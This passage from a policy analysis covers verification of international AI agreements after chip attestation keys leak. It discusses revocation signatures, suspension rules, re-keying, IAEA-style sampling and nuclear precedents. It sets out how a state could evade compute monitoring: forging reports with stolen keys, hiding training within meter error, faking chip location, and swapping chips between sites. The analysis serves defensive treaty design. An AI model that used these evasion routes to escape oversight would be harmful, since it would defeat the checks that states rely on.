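Leaving the decision to the manufacturer fails in both events. It would work better if B were the one cheating, which gives B another reason to object. The advantage of this approach is speed, since the manufacturer knows its own chips and can revoke a key within two weeks, as it did with the TEE.fail bot.

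An international body could be fairer, but it would need access to chips that A controls. It would also have enormous power if it could revoke the keys for a whole generation of chips. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* estimates that replacing 4 million of Nvidia's H100 chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Harack and colleagues take no position on whether an AI agreement needs such a body, but they think institutions are most valuable when three or more states have to follow complicated procedures together. If the only parties were two rivals, they would probably fight over every appointment.

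If countries A and B must both sign a revocation, A cannot halt monitoring by falsely claiming that an attestation key is compromised, but it can refuse to sign the revocation of a key it has stolen. Requiring fewer signatures does not remove the problem, for example when A and B each hold two signing keys and a neutral country holds one.

| Signatures needed | Who can revoke | Who can block |
|---|---|---|
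| 2 of 5 | Either state alone | Neither state, even with the neutral country |
| 3 of 5 | Both states, or either one with the neutral country | Both states, or either one with the neutral country |
| 4 of 5 | Both states together | Either state alone |

If a revocation needs t of n signatures, any group holding n − t + 1 keys can block it. With a threshold of three, the neutral country has the deciding vote when A and B disagree, which is the same role the international body would have. The other thresholds let one state revoke keys or block a revocation on its own.

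The effect of requiring every party's signature also depends on what the parties are signing. Harack and colleagues discuss joint control of licences that chips must keep renewing. If every party must sign a licence, any party can stop the chips by refusing, and destroying one of five storage sites would prevent all future licences. If every party must sign a revocation, any party can block it, and losing one of the five keys would leave every compromised chip key in force permanently. The parties could instead give attestation keys short-lived certificates that need joint renewal. B could then let a suspect certificate lapse by refusing to sign, but a state that wanted to end monitoring could do the same.

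Ansari found no prototype of such joint control over training runs. Open questions include who should be allowed to sign and what happens when a signatory does not respond. The second question would matter a great deal in a crisis, when a state might stop responding.

Separate lists seem the best starting point. They fit existing software. *TrustMee* (2026), a design for checking reports from different kinds of chip, lets the verifier's operator choose which signers of checking software to trust and leaves open how to choose. B can protect itself from a forged report as soon as it becomes suspicious, without A's permission. A could still refuse B's reports, but it would have to explain the refusal itself instead of pointing to a company's list.

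Separate lists would let B refuse honest reports. B would then lose information about A's chips, which should discourage casual refusals, but B might accept that loss to get more intrusive inspections or an excuse to leave the treaty. An agreement among many states would also become confusing if they accepted different keys.

### What a refusal should set in motion

The parties can limit abuse by letting each state refuse any key but making the consequences for the other side depend on the evidence. The periods in this table are illustrative.

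| Evidence | Status of the key under the treaty | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| A report names a chip that was switched off in front of inspectors when the report was signed | Suspended at once | Revoked after 10 days unless the owner can explain the report |
| Independent engineers reproduce a flaw that exposes keys | Suspended if the machine is still unpatched 30 days after its owner could get the update | Revoked when the machine gets a new key |
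| A state makes a claim without a demonstration | In force, with new reports marked as disputed | The claim lapses after 30 days unless a panel extends it |

A state could also show that the disputed key has leaked by signing a random message with it, as in the test for false alarms. Harack and colleagues note, however, that a state may withhold what its spies have learned, because revealing it could expose the source. Under separate lists, that state could still stop relying on the key, but it could not demand anything from the owner until it produced evidence.

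A lost connection should not be enough to suspend a key, because AI chips often fail or need maintenance. The parties could require the owner to explain the lost connection within a set time.

Suspension should come before revocation, as it did in Estonia, but the chips should keep signing reports during the suspension. The verifier would discard those reports if the panel upholds the claim and count them if the panel rejects it. Mets and Parsovs suggested a similar rule for Estonian signatures. This rule would remove much of the reward for a false alarm, because A's chips would still have to report while the panel investigated.

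A deadline for patching should start when the owner can get the update. Computer makers can take months to release a BIOS update, so a 30-day limit counted from publication would penalise owners who had nothing to install yet. The company would have to supply both states on the same day and certify new keys within a fixed period. If it failed, B should not count as in breach for lacking a certificate that only a company in A could issue.

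The treaty should also state that a revoked key is not proof of cheating. Most revocations would probably result from manufacturers' mistakes, and a single flaw could affect every chip in both countries. If revocation implied guilt, a state that discovered a leak would have good reason to hide it. By contrast, *Verifying International Agreements on AI* says the parties could treat a refusal to cooperate as a procedural violation, or presume that it indicates a substantive one, as happens in nuclear non-proliferation. Missing a deadline for handing over a disputed chip could count as a procedural violation.

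### Appeals and arms-control precedents

The arms-control precedents in this literature mostly concern ambiguous findings, and help only indirectly when monitoring equipment has failed. One is the permanent consultative commission, where experts from both sides meet to settle doubts about compliance. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* lists steps to take if clarification fails, from a focused investigation to a temporary shutdown of computing clusters. It also mentions that the IAEA responds to some ambiguous findings by recounting a facility's nuclear material, which is slow and costly. Recounting chips would show whether any were missing, but not whether anyone had copied their keys.

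Either state could appeal to such a commission, where a neutral engineer would break ties. During the appeal, B should remain free to ignore the disputed key, since forcing it to accept reports it believes are forged would defeat the purpose of verification. The commission would decide only whether A had to replace keys or accept inspections.

Some appeals would depend on an attack method that neither side wanted to reveal. Harack and colleagues propose that human assessors examine sensitive AI code or data in a neutral data centre and report only one bit per judgement. The same arrangement could let engineers test an attack and report only whether it worked. The engineers would still remember the method, so the two states might restrict their employment for years afterwards.

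Harack and colleagues also warn that a state can abuse challenge inspections, in which one side asks to see a particular site, by requesting access for reasons unrelated to the treaty. A state could similarly use a disputed key as a pretext for an inspection. The parties might therefore limit how many inspections each can demand in a year, and deduct one from a party's allowance if the commission finds that it invented a claim.

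### If the manufacturer's signing key leaks

A thief with the manufacturer's signing key could certify fake chips and sign revocation lists that blocked genuine chips or left out stolen keys. The manufacturer could not safely announce a replacement key in a message signed with the old one, because the thief could sign a rival announcement.

The parties would therefore have to choose a successor root key in advance. The company could generate it and keep the private half offline, while both states' verifiers stored the public half from the start. If the company alone held the private half, A's government might gain control of both roots. Splitting the private half between the company and B would prevent that but allow either to block the changeover. A neutral country could hold a third share, with any two shares enough to sign. Harack and colleagues mention the ceremony at which keyholders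 sign the root of the internet's secure naming system as a precedent for managing important keys through a physical procedure.

A shared register of chips would let most of them keep working. Suppose it lists 10,000 chips, both states recorded the public keys of 9,000 of them before June, and the issuer's key could have leaked at any time since then. The leak did not expose those 9,000 chips' own keys, so each chip could sign a new random challenge and receive a certificate under the successor root. Inspectors would have to examine the other 1,000, because someone who stole the issuer's key could have invented some of them.

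Ansari describes a proposed licensing design that hardwires the issuer's public key into the chip's read-only memory, so no update could replace that key if the matching private key leaked. A treaty that relied on such chips would need the manufacturer to build in a second public key from the start. The parties could also switch to the second key if the manufacturer went bankrupt or its government forbade it to certify the other side's chips.

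## How would verification continue while keys are being replaced?

Suppose a state has declared 100,000 AI chips under a treaty, in 12,500 servers of eight chips each. Researchers then announce a flaw that lets anyone with access to a server copy its chips' attestation keys. From that day, the inspecting state can't tell genuine reports from forged ones, and it needs another way to check each chip until that chip has a new key. No published proposal appears to work through such a replacement, so this scenario is inferred from the real cases and from general proposals for AI verification.

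| Stage | Who acts | Likely duration | Basis for the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspension | Whoever the treaty authorises | 1 to 12 days | Estonia suspended its cards a day after deciding to; Intel revoked the TEE.fail key after 12 days |
| Interim monitoring | Inspectors and the owner | Until each chip has a new key | No precedent for AI chips |
| Patching | Manufacturer, computer makers and owner | None to 11 months | Flashbots patched before publication; BIOS updates took 37 to 329 days |
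| Re-provisioning | Issuer, owner and inspectors | 3 to 5 months | Estonians renewed 494,000 cards in five months; three months assumes ten inspection teams |
| Re-examining old reports | Inspecting state | Several months, alongside the other stages | No precedent |
| Return to normal | Both states | Up to a month | Verifiers may store Intel's data for 30 days |

The whole process might take four or five months if a patch exists when researchers announce the flaw, but it could take well over a year if some servers have to wait for the slowest BIOS update.

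### Switching the chips off

The safest course during a suspension is to stop using the chips. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which campaigns against building superintelligent AI, takes this approach in a draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). When verification can't give enough assurance, the treaty would require the owner to power the chips down while inspectors confirm that they stay off.

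*Verifying International Agreements on AI* reserves such pauses for extreme cases because of their economic cost. At $2 per chip-hour, a price the paper uses in another estimate, 100,000 idle chips would cost their owner $4.8 million a day, or about $440 million over three months. If servers got new keys at a steady rate, the treaty could halve that cost by letting each one restart as soon as it had them. The owner would then have a reason to hurry, as Estonian cardholders did once they had lost access to services.

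If the chips stay on, the inspecting state has to decide how much hidden work it can tolerate. MIRI's draft prohibits training runs of more than 10^24 arithmetic operations. Nvidia's H100 chip can perform up to 989 trillion operations a second, and developers commonly achieve about half of that in training. At that rate, 1,000 H100s would reach the limit in 23 days, and 100 would in under eight months.

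### Watching chips that stay on

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* describes six layers of verification that are meant to work largely independently. The flaw disables the layer that relies on security features in the chips. That leaves network taps, sensors such as power meters, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence.

Inspectors could also visit to count chips, examine them for tampering and install cameras. According to MIRI's *Summary* of its research on verification, they could do this almost immediately with current technology, provided the owner let them in. Ansari agrees that inspections are ready for use but notes that they take a lot of labour and can't provide continuous monitoring. Cameras help with continuous monitoring, but they show who touched a server, not what it computed.

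Location checks would not substitute for attestation while keys are being replaced, because they also rely on a private key. Under some proposals, a chip would prove its location by sending signed replies to distant servers, which time the replies. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warns that anyone who extracted the signing key could fake the chip's location.

A few ordinary electricity meters can measure a whole data centre's power use. Ansari points out that power use alone does not distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate simulation, and that no published study gives the rate of false alarms. Software that also used data on network traffic and chip activity identified training with 95% accuracy, but nobody has systematically tested it against an owner trying to disguise the work. If the inspectors' estimate of power use were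 off by 1%, the owner could hide the work of about 1,000 chips, enough to reach the draft treaty's limit in just over three weeks.

Network taps copy a sample of the data passing between chips so that inspectors can compare it with the work the owner declared. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* notes that tapping all of this traffic would require redesigned hardware, and that simpler taps would capture only part of it. Taps are also useless if the chips encrypt their traffic and the owner withholds the decryption key.

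Limiting the connections between chips may be easier. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests dividing a data centre into groups of, say, 128 chips. Each group's outside link could carry a finished model's answers but not the much larger volume of data that chips exchange during training. Inspectors would need physical access but would not have to see any code. The limit would lose its value over a long gap, because 128 H100s alone could perform almost 10^24 operations in six months. Training methods that need little communication would weaken it further. Ansari reports that startups have already used them to train models of up to 10 billion parameters across continents over ordinary internet connections.

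Whistleblower programmes and interviews need no new hardware. Large AI projects involve many people who might talk. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google listed 1,254 for Gemini. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests that staff regularly visit an office under the inspecting state's control, so that their employer can't tell who reported something. But a state could restrict a violation to a few loyal, closely watched people, and it will need fewer of them as AI takes over more of the engineering. Copying keys also takes fewer people than training a model. Intelligence agencies can work without the owner's cooperation, although other countries may find it hard to check their reports.

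Most of these substitutes would have to be in place before the flaw appeared. Harack and colleagues think states could verify how data centres are used within a few years if they installed special-purpose monitoring hardware and built a data centre that both sides had checked. States that waited for an emergency would probably have only inspectors, cameras, electricity meters and informants, and might have to switch off most of the chips.

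### Getting the new key into the right chip

A new key can be trusted only if it is inside the right chip and nobody has tampered with that chip. The chip would normally identify itself with its old key, but its owner may now have a copy of that key.

Suppose the issuer asks a chip to generate a new key pair and return the public key, signed with the old private key. An owner who has stolen the old private key can generate the pair on a laptop, sign the new public key with the stolen key, and receive a genuine certificate without involving the chip. The owner can then sign any report in the chip's name with a key that the issuer certified after the flaw was fixed.

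Remote renewal is safe only if the chip has another secret that the flaw did not expose. The TPMs affected by ROCA could use their endorsement keys for this, and Intel's processors could use their root secrets. With such a secret, renewal could be quick. At the rate Estonians renewed their cards in the busiest week, renewing 100,000 chips would take five days.

Without one, inspectors have to visit the chips in person. They could disconnect a server from every network so that no other machine could respond in its place, compare its chips with the treaty's register, and look for added circuitry. They would then install patched firmware that both states had examined, have each chip generate a key pair, read out the public keys over a short cable, record them, and seal the server. The owner would want to erase its models and data first and have its own staff accompany the inspectors, as host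 countries do during nuclear inspections. If ten teams each handled 20 servers a day, they would finish in about 63 working days. That rate is a guess, and a trial on a few hundred servers would give a better estimate.

Inspectors also need a way to recognise each chip. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) suggests requiring unique identifiers, but an owner might copy an identifier onto an undeclared chip and move the original to a secret site. Ansari mentions physical unclonable functions as a possible remedy that needs more research. These use tiny manufacturing differences as a chip's fingerprint. Inspectors would have to record the fingerprints before anyone had a reason to swap chips.

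The parties could also add a separate security module or replace the chips.

| Method | What it needs | Time for 100,000 chips | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote renewal | A secret the flaw did not expose | About a week after patching | The issuer may certify a fake if that secret has leaked too |
| Renewal with inspectors | Access to every server | About three months | The owner can steal the new keys later if the flaw needs only physical access |
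| Separate security module | A module both states trust | Up to two years to design and test, then installation | The owner may feed it false information |
| Replacement | Chips without the flaw | Weeks if they are in production, years if not | About $3 billion at $30,000 a chip |

The two-year figure comes from *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, which describes a secure processor that countries could fit to existing AI chips, possibly in an enclosure that destroys the chip if someone tampers with it. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* says separate devices should be easier to secure than AI chips, because designers don't have to trade security for speed, but notes that such devices also have a poor security record.

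Supply may not be the main obstacle to replacement. One forecast had Nvidia shipping 1.5 to 2 million H100s in 2024, so 100,000 chips would be about three weeks' output. The wait would be much longer if every chip on the market had the flaw. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years just to develop a different hardware change, tamper-resistant meters for AI chips.

When a second secret probably survives but the inspecting state is not certain, remote renewal could be combined with inspection. The owner would renew every key remotely. Inspectors would then visit a random sample of chips and have each one, disconnected from the network, sign a random number with its new key. A chip whose new key was actually on a laptop would fail, provided its firmware did not let the owner load a key from outside.

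### How many chips should inspectors examine?

*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) proposes that inspectors pick chips at random by their identifiers and check them for tampering, with the owner providing access. If the owner has tampered with 1% of the chips, the chance that n randomly chosen chips are all untampered is about 0.99^n. This falls below 5% at n = 299, so inspectors who examine about 300 chips have a 95% chance of finding at least one tampered chip.

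The IAEA's glossary of nuclear safeguards gives a formula that takes account of the total number of items:

n = N × (1 − β^(1/D))

Here N is the number of chips, D is the number of bad ones, β is the acceptable chance of missing them all, and n is the sample size. With N = 100,000, D = 1,000 and β = 0.05, n is 300 after rounding up. The total makes little difference if the proportion of bad chips stays the same. For 10,000 chips of which 100 are bad, n is 296.

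Inspectors need a much larger sample if the owner has tampered with fewer chips, or if inspectors can examine a bad chip without noticing the tampering. The IAEA calls the chance of recognising a bad item the identification probability. If this probability is r, the required sample is roughly the formula's result divided by r.

| Tampered chips among 100,000 | Sample if inspectors recognise every one | If they recognise half | If they recognise one in ten |
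|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 300 | 599 | 2,992 |
| 100 | 2,952 | 5,903 | 29,514 |
| 10 | 25,887 | 51,774 | Impossible: 65% chance at most |
| 1 | 95,000 | Impossible: 50% chance at most | Impossible: 10% chance at most |

In the cells marked impossible, inspectors could examine all 100,000 chips and still not reach 95%.

To choose D, the IAEA divides the amount of nuclear material that would matter by the average amount in each item. An AI treaty could do the same with computing power. About 129 H100s could perform 10^24 operations in six months, so inspectors looking for 129 bad chips would need a sample of about 2,300 chips. If both states finished the replacement in three months, the owner would need twice as many hidden chips to do the same work, so a sample of about 1,150 would be enough. This works only if verifiers accept each key for only one registered chip. Otherwise, one stolen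 key could be used for all the bad chips.

The IAEA often accepts less than a 95% chance of detection, commonly 20%, 50% or 90%. If 1,000 of the 100,000 chips were bad, that would mean examining 23, 70 or 230 chips. A low chance of detection may be enough to deter a state that expects regular inspections and has a lot to lose, but it seems inadequate for a check that decides whether to trust 100,000 new keys for years.

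The owner also must not know in advance which chips the inspectors will choose. At some nuclear fuel plants, operators file their data in a "mailbox" before learning whether inspectors will come. A chip owner could likewise file all 100,000 new public keys before inspectors draw the sample.

### Broken seals and failed cameras

Nuclear inspectors face a smaller version of this problem whenever a seal breaks or a camera fails. Seals and cameras give them "continuity of knowledge", an unbroken record that nobody has moved or opened anything since the last visit. *Surveying safeguarded material 24/7* (Fournier, 2016) explains that cameras and radiation detectors can watch an operation that takes weeks, such as refuelling a reactor, without inspectors present.

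Nuclear safeguards can continue after a seal is broken because inspectors can measure the material again if they lose the record of what happened to it. Nuclear Engineering International describes accounting for the material, backed by inspectors' own measurements, as the basic method, with seals and cameras as important complements.

If inspectors recount the plutonium in a store after a camera fails and find it all there, they know nobody has diverted it. Recounting AI chips would restore less assurance, because chips that are still in their racks could have been used to train a prohibited model during the gap. Inspectors can't reconstruct the missing period by measuring the chips afterwards, so an AI treaty needs overlapping monitors more than a nuclear treaty does.

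The IAEA can also inspect several sites at once to prevent "borrowing", in which a state moves material between sites so that inspectors count it twice. During re-provisioning, an owner could similarly move sound chips from one data centre to another and present them in place of chips it had tampered with. Inspecting both sites on the same day, or sealing each server as soon as its chips had new keys, would make this harder.

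Inspecting every server would be a large job by the standards of nuclear safeguards. In 2021 the IAEA had about 275 inspectors and verified about 27,900 seals. Sealing 12,500 servers in three months would equal almost half of that year's work on seals. Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024* reports that the agency carried out more than 3,000 field verification activities at over 1,300 sites in 2024.

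None of this works if the host state expels the inspectors. Georgia Tech's *This travel case holds a toolkit containing equipment for inspecting nuclear facilities* recounts that North Korea expelled its inspectors in 2009 and resumed work on uranium and plutonium within a few years. Outsiders have since relied on satellite images, airborne radioactive particles and seismic data. They would have even less evidence for AI chips, since a training run releases no radioactive particles and produces no seismic signal. Infrared images might show that a data centre was operating, but they would not identify the computations.

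### Does tampering leave evidence?

Ansari argues that hardware for AI agreements does not have to be tamper-proof. Companies mostly look for software weaknesses, and better-funded groups can physically attack some chips. To deter both, cheating only has to cost more than complying. A state with a specialised laboratory can defeat almost any protection on a single chip, but not on thousands. Ansari therefore wants such attacks to leave evidence that inspectors can find later, as tampering with an IAEA seal does. This standard is easier to meet than tamper-proofing, and states could start working towards it without waiting for a perfect chip.

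Inspection suits attacks that alter the hardware, such as cutting into a chip to disable a limit on training. It suits key theft less well, because copying a key need not change the chip. An owner could remove an interposer like TEE.fail's before inspectors arrived, and some thefts need only software. In these cases, the identification probability in the sampling table would be zero, and even inspecting every chip would not reveal the theft.

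Once verifiers reject the old keys, past thefts of those keys no longer affect future reports, so inspectors do not need to detect them if the new keys are safe. Inspectors must make sure that each new key is inside its chip and detect any later attempt to reach it. A seal on the server's case can reveal physical attempts because it records that someone opened the case, even if they left the chip unmarked. It can't record software attacks, so the patch has to prevent them.

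### Returning to normal

The inspecting state would meanwhile sort the old reports by date and by how strongly it suspected each owner. It could start before the new keys were ready, because meter readings, camera footage and staff recollections are easiest to collect early. It might also keep extra monitoring at any data centre whose past reports it could no longer trust.

Both states could restore normal monitoring one data centre at a time. A site would qualify once every chip there had either a new key or a verified seal keeping it switched off, inspectors had found no tampering in the random sample, and verifiers had stopped accepting the old keys. If inspectors found even one tampered chip, they could draw a larger follow-up sample, as the IAEA does, and keep the site under interim monitoring until they had examined that sample.

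If the flaw was in software and the patch works, the inspectors can then remove most of the extra cameras and seals. If the flaw lets someone with physical access to the hardware steal keys, and no update can prevent it, as with TEE.fail, the cameras and seals would have to stay until the owner replaced the chips.
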